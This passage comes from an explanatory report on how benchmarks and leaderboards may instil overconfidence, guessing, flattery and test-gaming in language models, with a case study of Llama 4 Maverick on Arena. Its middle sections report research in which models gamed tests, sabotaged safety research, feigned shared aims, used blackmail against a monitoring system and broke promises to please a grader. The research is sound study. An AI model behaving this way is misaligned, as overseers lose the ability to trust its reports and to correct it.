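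Both measures of confidence rose in all nine comparisons, often with little change in accuracy. Calibration based on probabilities worsened in all nine, but calibration of stated confidence improved in six, because some of the pretrained models had stated too little confidence. Llama 3.1 8B got 82.2% of an easy science test right both before and after tuning, while its stated confidence rose from 49.2% to 90.4%, much closer to its accuracy. On MMLU, a harder test, its stated confidence rose from 48.2% to 91.8%, which was too high because its accuracy after tuning was only 68.4%.

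A model's stated confidence also depends on how researchers ask for it. Pretrained Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence was 27% to 60% on these tests, but figures from Damani and colleagues imply about 93% for the same model on HotpotQA. The questions and the procedure both differed. In one study the model judged an answer it had just reached by reasoning, and in the other it rated an option in a separate step.

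Other comparisons of models before and after instruction tuning are mixed. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% and calibration error by 13.1% on average across six pairs. Putting the question in a chat format, as consumer products do, added another 2.7% to the error. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested whether models could identify what a user wants. Tuning worsened calibration in five of its eight pairs and improved it in three, roughly halving the error in two of those. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports that tuning made models in both families it examined more confident in programs that failed. In one family, though, confidence also went from a slightly misleading guide to whether a program would fail to a slightly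 useful one.

These studies compare finished models without separating the effects of different parts of their training, so they don't show what raised the confidence. They do show that a chatbot can become overconfident without being trained on right answers. The experiments that reward correct answers are more informative because the researchers started from one model and controlled the reward.

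### When gaming a test spreads

Automatic tests have loopholes that sometimes let a model pass without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. Several experiments have found that the behavior spreads beyond the flawed test, so it can do more than inflate a score.

In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained models on written demonstrations of gaming harmless tasks, and the models then misbehaved in other ways. The researchers designed most of the demonstrations to show gaming, so the study is weak evidence of what models would learn from ordinary training. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) came closer to ordinary practice by using reinforcement learning on coding tasks with exploitable tests. Models that learned to exploit the tests also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious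 users and pretended to share their developers' aims.

Telling the models in the training prompt that gaming the tests was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, prevented most of this spread. The models still gamed the tests but didn't become broadly misaligned.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both results with Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that honest solutions failed, and told the model about the loopholes. They then checked its behaviour in situations unrelated to coding tests. In one, the model could use blackmail to block a new monitoring system. In another, it could fabricate evidence against a colleague to expand its role. Misbehaviour rose as the model learned to game the tests. It didn't rise in runs where the model never learned to game them, and with inoculation prompting it stayed close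 to the level of those runs.

A rule that applies only to tests can't explain misbehaviour in an office scenario. But the effect of the prompt suggests that the rewarded actions don't cause wider misbehaviour by themselves, since the same gaming had different consequences depending on whether the model had reason to regard it as cheating. Changing how the model regards gaming beforehand is difficult. Jose and Stastny also trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented gaming as useful to developers. It then spoke more favourably of gaming, yet became more misaligned after learning to do it. Its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55 per run, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. The benefit of inoculation prompting is also uncertain, because another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found none in the models it tested.

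These experiments made gaming easy, so they don't show how often it would arise unaided. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Countdown-Code*, using an arithmetic puzzle that models could either solve or get around by interfering with the program that checked it. The researchers separately verified whether models had actually solved the puzzle. Only two of eight small open models learned to game the check from reinforcement learning alone. The other six got better at the puzzle, even though the training would also have rewarded cheating.

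A small amount of bad example data changed this. The researchers first trained the models on nearly 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping every solution that passed the flawed check, as developers commonly do. About 1.2% of them were cheats. After the same reinforcement learning as before, Qwen2.5-7B gamed the check in 96% of cases, while Llama 3.1 8B still almost never did. Gaming can thus pass from one developer's model to another's through example data, even if the second developer's reward would not have taught it.

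Khalifa and colleagues then tested three of the trained models on HumanEval, a public coding benchmark. In the worst case, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an automated monitor classed 4% of the solutions that passed the tests visible to the model as gaming before training, and 41% afterwards. The form of gaming differed from the one in the puzzle, so the models had not just memorised a single trick. This suggests a broader readiness to satisfy a checker by any available means, but the models may instead have learned a general rule for tests, since HumanEval is also a coding task with visible tests.

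### Habits tied to a context

Training can give a model a general habit that appears only in contexts resembling the training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on a mixture of normal conversations and code with undisclosed security flaws. Even when flawed code made up 90% of the data, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. When the researchers asked the same questions but told the model to format its answers as code, 25% were misaligned. The figure was still 22.3% when flawed code made up only a fifth of the data. These misaligned answers went well beyond bad code, so the model had learned more than a narrow rule about how to write code.

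Changing the look of a request while keeping the question fixed is one of the best ways to tell the two readings apart. It also shows why a clean result on ordinary questions can mislead. Inoculation prompting, which trains a model on bad answers under an instruction that excuses them, had a similar weakness. After GPT-4.1 was trained this way on its own deliberately wrong trivia answers, it gave misaligned answers to 11.6% of unrelated questions when the same instruction was present. It gave no misaligned answers when the instruction was absent or asked for right answers instead.

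Later training can remove much of a habit that appears only in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o only on flawed code, then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest conversation. The rate of misaligned answers in the code format fell to 0.41%, though this was still about ten times the rate for ordinary questions. Commercial developers do far more such training. But they also sell models to programmers who use them on projects with automatic tests, the same context in which training rewarded gaming. For these users, a habit of gaming confined to tests would be a real defect.

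### Siding with the grader

Reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader wants and does that, is hard to observe because a reward-seeker and an honest model behave alike whenever the grader rewards honesty. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They train two copies of a model on synthetic documents. In one set, the grader prefers a certain behaviour and the developer prefers the opposite, and in the other set the preferences are reversed. The measure is

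(rate of the behaviour when the grader prefers it) − (rate when the developer prefers it).

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. The documents describe only what each party likes, not how AI models behave, so the copies have no example to imitate.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They started with harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints more often followed the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Their behavior changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so the model wasn't just becoming more responsive to documents about authority.

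They also tested honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its work only by breaking the promise. A late checkpoint broke it 87% of the time after reading documents saying that the grader rewarded finished tasks and the leadership rewarded honesty, and 9% of the time after reading the reverse. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. The late checkpoint had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so the documents didn't create the dishonesty, but a belief about the grader could sharply reduce it.

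Models that had learned to game tests were also more responsive. Training gpt-oss-120b to exploit its tests on short programming tasks raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points, and the gap for Kimi K2.5 rose from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned the exploits, so a narrow trick is unlikely to explain the increases.

Reward-seeking is a general habit, though it can look like a rule for tests. If the model thinks a grader wants honesty, it will be honest, so it may pass every honesty test. We don't know how it behaves in conversations where it sees no sign of a grader, because most of the evaluations were short coding tasks. The trend also comes from a single training run and was weak or uncertain on two of the four main coding evaluations. The released o3 had undergone safety training that these checkpoints lacked, so the result is evidence about what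 correctness training can instil, not about what remained in the product.

### Training rewards are not benchmarks

The rewards in these experiments closely resemble public benchmarks. HotpotQA is a public benchmark, and the coding problems that Jose and Stastny altered came from another, LiveCodeBench. But developers can still penalise behaviour that a leaderboard doesn't measure.

How much accuracy a developer would lose by doing so depends on the trait. Adding the Brier term lowered the accuracy of Damani and colleagues' models by less than one percentage point on the trained tasks, while the abstention fix that Kalai and colleagues tried on SimpleQA lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 points. Competition on accuracy therefore gives developers a strong reason not to let a model say "I don't know", but only a weak reason to let it misstate its confidence. If a model claims to be certain of everything,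 neglect is a more likely explanation than competitive pressure, unless *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* is right that better calibration usually reduces accuracy.

Competition could even discourage test-gaming. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, gaming displaced real problem-solving, and the models trained on examples without cheats solved the most puzzles, about 78%. A developer that wants a high score on a coding benchmark with hidden tests therefore has good reason to remove examples with cheats from its training data. If the benchmark has the same loophole as the training task, the developer has reason to keep them.

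Developers would reward right answers even without leaderboards, because answer keys and automatic tests are cheap to use and make models better at work that customers pay for. The experiments varied the reward, the example data and the instructions, but none varied how much a developer stood to gain from a public ranking.

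## Differences between released models

Training experiments can show that a scoring rule instils a trait. The third condition is that the trait survives everything else developers do to a model before releasing it. Outsiders can check this by asking every model on the market the same questions, even if they don't know how developers trained them. They have more data on bluffing than on any other trait.

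### How often models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health, business and software. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered them for difficulty. Models answer without search tools and are told in the prompt to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. Another language model marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The researchers work for the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2025), which made much the same case against unpenalised errors at the launch as Kalai and colleagues.

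The test's *hallucination rate* is

incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted).

The hallucination rate leaves out the questions that the model got right, so it measures how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining on the rest. If a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 45 wrong and abstains on 15, its hallucination rate is 45/60, or 75%. The test also has a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is −5 in this example.

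In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed hallucination rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The Google models ran at high effort and the other two at maximum effort. The effort setting controls how long a model reasons before it answers.

Some deployed models therefore still bluff, even when the prompt discourages it. The prompt makes the test similar to the open rubrics that Kalai and colleagues propose. The rates may understate guessing in ordinary use, since few people tell a chatbot to abstain when it is unsure.

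### What a fifteenfold spread implies

The highest of the four rates is about fifteen times the lowest, even though these companies sell to many of the same customers and compete on many of the same accuracy benchmarks. Competition on accuracy therefore does not force developers to release models that guess, since Google was able to release Argon and Carbon.

Google's Carbon may have given up some right answers by guessing less. Its net score was 54, the highest at the time, which together with its hallucination rate implies that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. The same calculation for Claude Opus 5.5 gives about 65% right and 17% wrong, so Opus would lead by six points on a leaderboard that counted only right answers. Some of that lead may come from guessing and some from knowledge, but we can't tell from the published figures how much comes from each.

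The spread is compatible with the weaker claim that accuracy benchmarks push every developer towards models that guess, and that some developers resist. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results from March 2026, more than half of the roughly 250 models and settings had hallucination rates above 80%. A shared pressure could explain why the typical rate was so high, but so could a tendency to guess left over from pretraining.

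The guessing rate also varies with a model's reasoning setting. In the March results, GPT-5.1 guessed on 51% of the questions it failed when reasoning effort was high and on 90% when reasoning was off. GPT-5.2 guessed more with more reasoning, rising from 61% at medium effort to 80% at its highest setting. Whoever chooses a product's default setting therefore also affects, perhaps unknowingly, how often it guesses.

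A low rate is not good in itself. According to Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate in September 2026, at 1%. A program that abstained on every question would have a rate of 0% and a net score of zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues first tested.

### When abstaining began to count

Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience to its headline ranking, the Intelligence Index, in January 2026, two months after the test's launch. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on the test made up 8% of the index from June, and the non-hallucination rate (1 minus the hallucination rate) made up 4%. Since September, the weights have been 10% and 5%.

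Accuracy still has twice the weight, but the combination discourages guessing more than it might seem to. Take a model with accuracy c and hallucination rate h that answers a question it would otherwise have skipped, with probability p of being right. Its expected gain on the index is proportional to

10p − 5 × (1 − p + ph) / (1 − c),

which is positive only if p is greater than 1 / (3 − 2c − h). For a model with 50% accuracy and a 50% hallucination rate, a guess pays only if it has at least a two-thirds chance of being right. The net score sets that threshold at one-half, and ordinary accuracy sets it at zero. At least one prominent ranking has thus rewarded abstention for most of 2026, although the rest of the index consists mainly of tests of ability.

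If developers respond to rankings, guessing should have fallen after January. For each developer, the table compares the March results of a model released shortly before the change with those of a model released after it. Both models were tested on the same 6,000 questions, at the highest reasoning setting listed.

| Developer | Models | Hallucination rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z AI | GLM-4.7 → GLM-5 | 90% → 34% | 29% → 27% |
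| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2-Flash → February 2026 update | 91% → 48% | 25% → 20% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro → Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% → 50% | 56% → 55% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 Thinking → Kimi K2.5 | 72% → 65% | 30% → 34% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 Max Thinking (preview) → Qwen3.5 397B | 91% → 89% | 28% → 31% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 → Claude Opus 4.6 | 60% → 61% | 46% → 46% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.3 Codex | 80% → 87% | 44% → 52% |
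| MiniMax | M2.1 → M2.5 | 67% → 89% | 20% → 26% |

Guessing fell sharply at three of the eight developers and changed little or rose at the others. xAI belongs with the first group. Its Grok 4 had a rate of 64% in March, and by April Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results showed its newer Grok 4.20 with the lowest rate of any model, 17%. The three developers in the table that cut guessing most lost a little accuracy, while the two whose models guessed more gained six and eight percentage points of accuracy. This would be expected if guesses earn points, though a newer model may also simply know more. GPT-5.3 Codex is an imperfect successor to GPT-5.2 because it is a coding model.

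OpenAI's improvement came later, with the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed on 92% of the questions it failed and Astra on 51%, while accuracy rose by four points (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The hallucination rate has a weight of 5% in the index, so its 41-point fall added about two points to Astra's score. Astra scored 53, six points above Sol and level with Claude Fable 5.1 for first place. It would have missed that tie if it had guessed as often as Sol.

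Anthropic's models show no clear trend. The accuracy and net score that Jackson and colleagues reported for Claude Opus 4.1 imply a hallucination rate of about 49%. The rate was about 60% for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and 50% for Opus 5.5, but the Opus 5.5 figure comes from a revised test. The firm that runs the test changed the grading model in August 2026, and in October it cut the question set to 3,000, removing questions that had become too easy and adding new ones. Small changes in the rate across those dates, including the rise from 51% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, may therefore mean nothing. The fall from 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 11% and 4% for the two Gemini 4 models is probably too large to be explained by the revisions.

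### Other reasons for guessing to fall

The timing is at most weak evidence, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came out on 19 February, only weeks after the index changed, and much of the work on it must have been done before then. Google could have been responding to the test itself, which had been public since November, or to customers who had complained for years about false answers.

Developers also compete directly on honesty. OpenAI advertised a hallucination rate when it launched GPT-6 Astra, and *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) traces the figure through archived copies of the announcement. It started at 4.2%, dropped to 2% when OpenAI republished the post, and later returned to 4.2%. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the available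 model's performance. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, pointed out that the accompanying technical document gave barely any details of the test and omitted the number of questions. Astra's rate was 51% by Artificial Analysis's definition. The two figures needn't conflict, since they come from different tests, but they would give buyers very different pictures of the model.

Some developers may have trained their models specifically for the honesty test. The AA-Omniscience prompt always includes an instruction to abstain when unsure, and a model could learn to follow that instruction but still present guesses as facts without it. In October, 86 models scored almost the same on the public and private questions (correlation 0.991, average difference 0.2 points), so leaked questions are not the problem. But this comparison can't detect training for the format, because both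 sets of questions use the same prompt. Asking the questions again without the instruction would show how much of the improvement carries over to ordinary use.

### A successor that scored lower

Developers sometimes release a model that loses accuracy by abstaining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's small models on SimpleQA. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank the older model higher, even though it made nearly three times as many errors. Deducting a twentieth of a point for each error would reverse the order.

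The March results from Artificial Analysis show the same pattern with different questions. At high effort, o4-mini had an accuracy of 24.6% and a hallucination rate of 80%, while GPT-5 mini had 24.0% and 54%. So the difference isn't limited to SimpleQA or to OpenAI's own testing.

OpenAI's release of a model that was less accurate on a well-known benchmark is evidence against a strong version of the claim. The loss was only two points, though, and GPT-5 mini could make up for it elsewhere. The improvement in hallucination rate was also uneven across OpenAI's range. Full-size GPT-5 had a rate of 82% in the March results, not much better than the 87% of o3, an earlier reasoning model. OpenAI writes that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations, although it blames leaderboards that score only accuracy for encouraging guesses.

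### Personality over time

Flattery and wordiness have no equivalent of AA-Omniscience, with hundreds of models measured the same way. Findeis and colleagues offer the best view of how such traits have changed. They gave 500 requests from Arena to eleven models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, released over about a year, and compared each answer with GPT-4o's by the method they had used on Arena's votes. (They checked whether Gemini, which did the comparing, treated its own family differently and found an effect too small to change the broad results.)

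The three model families stayed similar in how much they raised ethical considerations and converged in how much they complimented the user, but they differed markedly in their use of bold and italics. The GPT models' personality was the least stable of the three.

If all three companies were shaping their models to please Arena's voters, the models' styles would probably converge, at least on traits that win many votes. Their convergence on compliments fits that explanation, but it could also come from a shared reaction to the public complaints about GPT-4o's flattery in 2025, or from the companies copying one another. The differences in bold and italics are only weak evidence against the explanation, because bold text by itself wins very few votes. With three or four models per family, it's hard to conclude more.

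Some personality changes have nothing to do with rankings. Findeis and colleagues mention that OpenAI's models at one point brought up goblins far too often, a habit that leaderboards are unlikely to reward and that the company traced to flawed personality training.

*Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) compared eighteen models and found that their core reasoning abilities were becoming alike, while interactive traits such as sycophancy still differed. This pattern is easier to explain if benchmarks mostly shape the traits they measure and companies decide the others. However, the paper's scores came from a single automated judge.

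### Verbal habits and answer length

*Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent survey of how models write. It covers eight developers up to 1 October 2026 and defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression with little connection to what the conversation needs, such as routine praise for a question. The survey found good studies of older models but few comparable measurements of the newest ones, so for those it relies mostly on developers' own documents and users' posts. These sources can suggest what to measure, but they can't show how common a habit is.

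In the posts, some users complained that GPT-6 Astra's prose had become denser and harder to read, while others found Claude Opus 5.5 clearer than its predecessor. Complaints about Grok 4.7 included long preambles and repeated explanations. These posts don't describe a consistent trend toward padding and praise. Anthropic said in its announcement of Opus 5.5 that users had objected to opaque phrasing and jargon, and that the model now put its main point earlier. If that account is right, product feedback changed the model's style without pressure from a leaderboard.

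There is little data on whether answers have become longer, even though length matters a lot to Arena's voters. Token counts are available for many models, but they are a poor substitute because the totals can include hidden reasoning as well as the answer the user reads, as Wu and colleagues point out. Artificial Analysis reports that, at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra produced 27,000 tokens per task on the Intelligence Index, while Claude Fable 5.1 produced 78,000 for the same score. Since every token costs money, developers have a commercial reason to keep output short. This counteracts Arena's reward for longer answers, which style control has also reduced.

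### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is common in released models, but the evidence on whether it is growing is poor. Wu and colleagues summarise a 2026 study in *Science* by Myra Cheng and colleagues, which found that eleven models affirmed users' actions on average 49% more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, answers that validated people made them more convinced they were right and less willing to repair a conflict, yet participants preferred and trusted the assistants that gave such answers. Even without Arena, then, a developer that follows its users' preferences has a motive to keep the trait.

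Anthropic audits its newer models for unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition, scoring them from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Over roughly 4,000 automated investigations of each model, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60, slightly better than Opus 5's 1.77. Because the audit uses its own scenarios, the scores don't measure how often users meet flattery.

Different tests of sycophancy give different results for which models are worst. Wu and colleagues report that models rank differently on a test that challenges their answers with rebuttals than on one that simulates a patient pressing for a particular answer. A model can also stick to a fact when challenged and still tell a user that he was right to shout at his sister. Any correlation between sycophancy and leaderboard rank would therefore depend heavily on the choice of test.

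### Gaming tests

Ordinary coding scores don't show how often released models game tests. ImpossibleBench, which Ziqian Zhong and colleagues published in 2025, detects gaming by changing the tests in existing coding benchmarks so that they contradict the written instructions. A model that follows the instructions must fail, so every pass is a case of gaming. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version. That model is now several generations old, and results on impossible tasks are weak evidence of how often a model cheats when an honest solution exists.

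Newer benchmarks tend to build checks for cheating into the score. FrontierCode 2.0, which has a weight of 15% in the current Intelligence Index, gives no credit for an attempt if a scanner finds that the model looked up the solution, according to Artificial Analysis. AutomationBench-AA, which tests office workflows, gives none if the model breaks a rule. Terminal-Bench 4.0 runs its tests in a separate container that the model can't reach. Where these defences work, a developer gains nothing on the leaderboard from a model that cheats in those ways. But the published scores count cheating and ordinary failure together, so readers can't tell from them whether cheating has become rarer.

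### Rank and traits

No published study appears to correlate models' places on a public leaderboard with how much they flatter, pad their answers or game tests. For bluffing, the closest evidence is from Jackson and colleagues, who compared results on their test, AA-Omniscience, with the 2025 Intelligence Index, which did not yet include it. They concluded that a high overall score did not reliably predict a low hallucination rate. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the index but guessed a great deal, while the older Llama 3.1 405B, which most rankings placed well below the leading models, did well on AA-Omniscience.

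The March results also show no clear pattern. The ten most accurate entries had hallucination rates from 50% to 92%. Repeating the comparison with today's index would be partly circular because the index now includes the hallucination rate.

Even a strong correlation would not establish the cause, because models from different companies differ in size, pretraining text, later training and default settings all at once. Models from the same company share much of their data and many of their developers, so 250 leaderboard entries are closer to twenty independent cases. A model's name also does not always identify the version people tested. Xiaomi, for example, replaced the model behind MiMo-V2.6-Pro three days after its launch without changing the name.

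The biggest problem is that every large developer competes on benchmarks, and more data of the same kind wouldn't solve it. If that competition raised every model's tendency to guess by the same amount, comparing the models wouldn't reveal the effect. Following one developer over time removes some of the other differences, but the January change to the index applied to all developers at once, so this approach also lacks an unaffected group for comparison.

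Comparing the variants that a developer tests before a release would be far more informative than comparing released models, because the variants can share the same pretraining and nearly all of the later training. If a company published each variant's scores on public benchmarks and on tests of bluffing and flattery, and said which variant it chose, outsiders could see whether choosing the top benchmark scorer also meant choosing a model that bluffs or flatters more.

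## Two cases from 2025, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o

Developers rarely publish the variants they reject, but in April 2025 outsiders were able to compare two versions of Llama 4 Maverick, the one Meta had entered on Chatbot Arena and the one it released. That month, OpenAI also withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users. The company then explained which tests the update had passed and who had doubted it.

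### The version on the leaderboard

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April as an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), reported an Arena score of 1417, which ranked second, for an "experimental chat version". According to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the score was slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the tested version was labelled as optimised for conversation.

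People who tried the public model soon noticed that it behaved quite differently. Interconnects' *Llama 4* reports that the difference remained even on services that used Meta's recommended standing instructions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, blamed the uneven quality on services that hadn't finished setting up the model, and denied that Meta had trained on test sets.

The organisation behind Arena, then called LMArena, responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, with the requests, answers and votes. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta's reading of the rules was not what it expected from developers, and that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

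LMArena then tested the public version. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that it ranked 32nd by 12 April, but notes that score differences between models were often marginal. When LMArena applied style control, its correction for length and formatting, the experimental version fell only from second place to fifth, so length and formatting seem to explain only part of its lead over the public version. The experimental version may also have given better answers, or had other habits that voters liked and the correction didn't cover.

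Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. His knowledge may be second-hand, because by his own account he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

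### How the two Mavericks differed

Findeis and colleagues had no access to the experimental Arena version, so they used its answers from the published contests. They gave the same requests to the public version and had an AI annotator judge each pair of answers, as they had done for Arena's votes. A positive strength in the table means the Arena version showed more of the trait.

| More in the Arena version | Strength | Less in the Arena version | Strength |
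|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose | 0.97 | Concise | −0.75 |
| Bold and italics | 0.96 | Formal language | −0.37 |
| Enthusiastic tone | 0.95 | Keeps to the requested format | −0.14 |
| Engages with the user | 0.95 | Avoidant tone | −0.07 |
| Personal pronouns | 0.94 | Admits limitations or uncertainty | −0.03 |

A strength of 0.97 means that the Arena version was wordier in at least 97% of pairs. That is consistent enough to count as a disposition, at least for the kinds of requests that Arena's visitors make.

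Length and structured formatting were also the traits that Arena voters had favoured most in 2024, so the first two rows are what one would expect from tuning for Arena. The enthusiasm and informality are harder to explain. A cheerful tone wins few votes once length is held constant, and people in the MultiPref data favoured more formal answers, with a strength of 0.10 to 0.13. These traits may have accompanied others that voters did reward, or the preferences in Meta's tuning data may have differed from those of Arena voters.

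It is less clear whether any of this is undesirable. Some users like long, lively answers. Following the requested format less reliably is a small but real defect, and the versions hardly differed in how often they admitted uncertainty. Flattery isn't among the ten traits listed, so the comparison doesn't show whether the Arena version flattered people more.

Standing instructions may explain part of the difference, since Arena still let developers choose them for their public models in April 2026.

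### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

At the end of April, Singh and colleagues published an audit of Arena covering 2 million contests and 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find models that companies were testing under anonymous labels, they collected random contests from the site between January and March 2025. They identified 10 from Google, in addition to Meta's 27 variants, all from March. Meta's total was 43 when they included Arena's separate ranking for questions about images. They found no anonymous models from academic laboratories.

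Singh and colleagues objected mainly to selective disclosure. A developer could test many variants, release one and leave the other scores unpublished. The researchers simulated how much this inflates the published score, but they report the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

The paper also describes how a leaderboard can affect which model a company releases. Near the end of development, a company typically has several candidates of similar overall quality, each better at different tasks, and a clear lead on an Arena-style ranking can decide which one it chooses. The Cohere researchers' experience gives this account some weight, but they don't document a case.

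Private testing gives developers data as well as scores. A developer that runs its model on its own servers sees every request the model receives. The researchers' share of requests rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. Arena also showed some models far more often than others. On the busiest day, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of contests, while the maximum for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. Over the whole period, Google received an estimated 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

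Old requests are useful for preparing because people send some of them again. Of the requests sent in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025.

Singh and colleagues tested the value of such data by training a small model on mixes with different shares of Arena data. On ArenaHard, with GPT-4o as the judge and Llama 3.1 8B as the opponent, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. Its MMLU scores were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% respectively, so the Arena data had little effect on general knowledge. If Arena's voters had judged as GPT-4o did, the full gain in win rate would have been equivalent to about 200 Arena points.

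### LMArena's reply

LMArena disputed most of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It estimated that the benefit of private testing is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks to nothing as new votes come in. A rough calculation supports that order of magnitude. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points. If 50 identical copies were tested, the highest rating would on average be 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points.

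The simulation gave larger numbers because it also let the variants differ in true strength, by an amount that LMArena considers arbitrary. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note setting out LMArena's objection, argues that choosing among variants that really differ is no problem, since "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job". In a public statement quoted by The Decoder, the organisers called it "a positive thing" if pre-release testing helps models optimise for people's preferences.

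This is a good answer to the charge of score inflation, but it strengthens the concern about dispositions. A developer that picks the top scorer is then choosing mostly on real differences between models, including differences in style. That choice is an improvement only to the extent that voters prefer the right things.

LMArena also objected that the training experiment used ArenaHard, which involves no human votes. LMArena is right that the experiment doesn't measure gains on Arena, and nobody appears to have published one that does. Singh and colleagues had defended using ArenaHard by citing its 98.6% correlation with Arena's ranking, but a correlation across existing models doesn't guarantee that a model trained to do well on one will gain as much on the other.

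On some other points the two sides are closer than they sound. Their dispute over the share of open models, for example, was mostly about which models count as open. LMArena complained that the paper put open models at 8.8% of the leaderboard when the official figure was 40.9%. The paper's revised version lists fully open-source models at 8.9% of the data and open-weight models at 29.7%, a total of 38.6%.

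They disagree more seriously about access. Singh and colleagues think only some companies knew they could test many variants. LMArena says that any developer could do so under a policy it had published in March 2024, and that large companies submit more models because they make more. It also says it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January, including image models, which was two to three times as many as for companies such as OpenAI. Both accounts could be accurate if the policy was open to everyone but mainly benefited the companies that knew how to use it.

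The organisers also stressed that they publish a score only for the model a developer releases. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, thought this avoided the main issue, because a company can still use the scores to choose which model to release and not disclose the others. He wanted each ranking to show how many variants the developer had tried and how they had scored. This information would also help researchers study dispositions, especially if developers published sample answers.

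### Maverick and the four conditions

The first condition, that the scoring rewards the trait, holds for at least some of the traits that distinguished the Arena version. Voters favour long, structured answers, and the Arena version gave more of them and ranked 30 places higher.

The second is probable because LMArena says that Meta customised the model for human preference, and the differences in style were nearly uniform across requests. But Meta hasn't explained how it made this version, so it is still hard to separate the effects of training from those of standing instructions.

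The third condition fails for the model that people could download. That model was more concise and more formal than the experimental version, whatever effect Arena's votes had on the latter. The evidence is incomplete because Meta also put Llama 4 into its assistant in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram on the day of the release, and Meta didn't say in its announcement which version those users got.

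The fourth condition, that benchmark competition is the cause, has better support here than in almost any other case. Meta advertised the score of the experimental version but didn't release that version, so its most obvious use was to rank well. If both versions came from the same pretrained model, as their names suggest, pretraining is unlikely to explain their differences. Meta could still have built the chatty version as a candidate for its own apps and entered it on Arena afterwards, in which case benchmark competition would explain only why Meta entered it.

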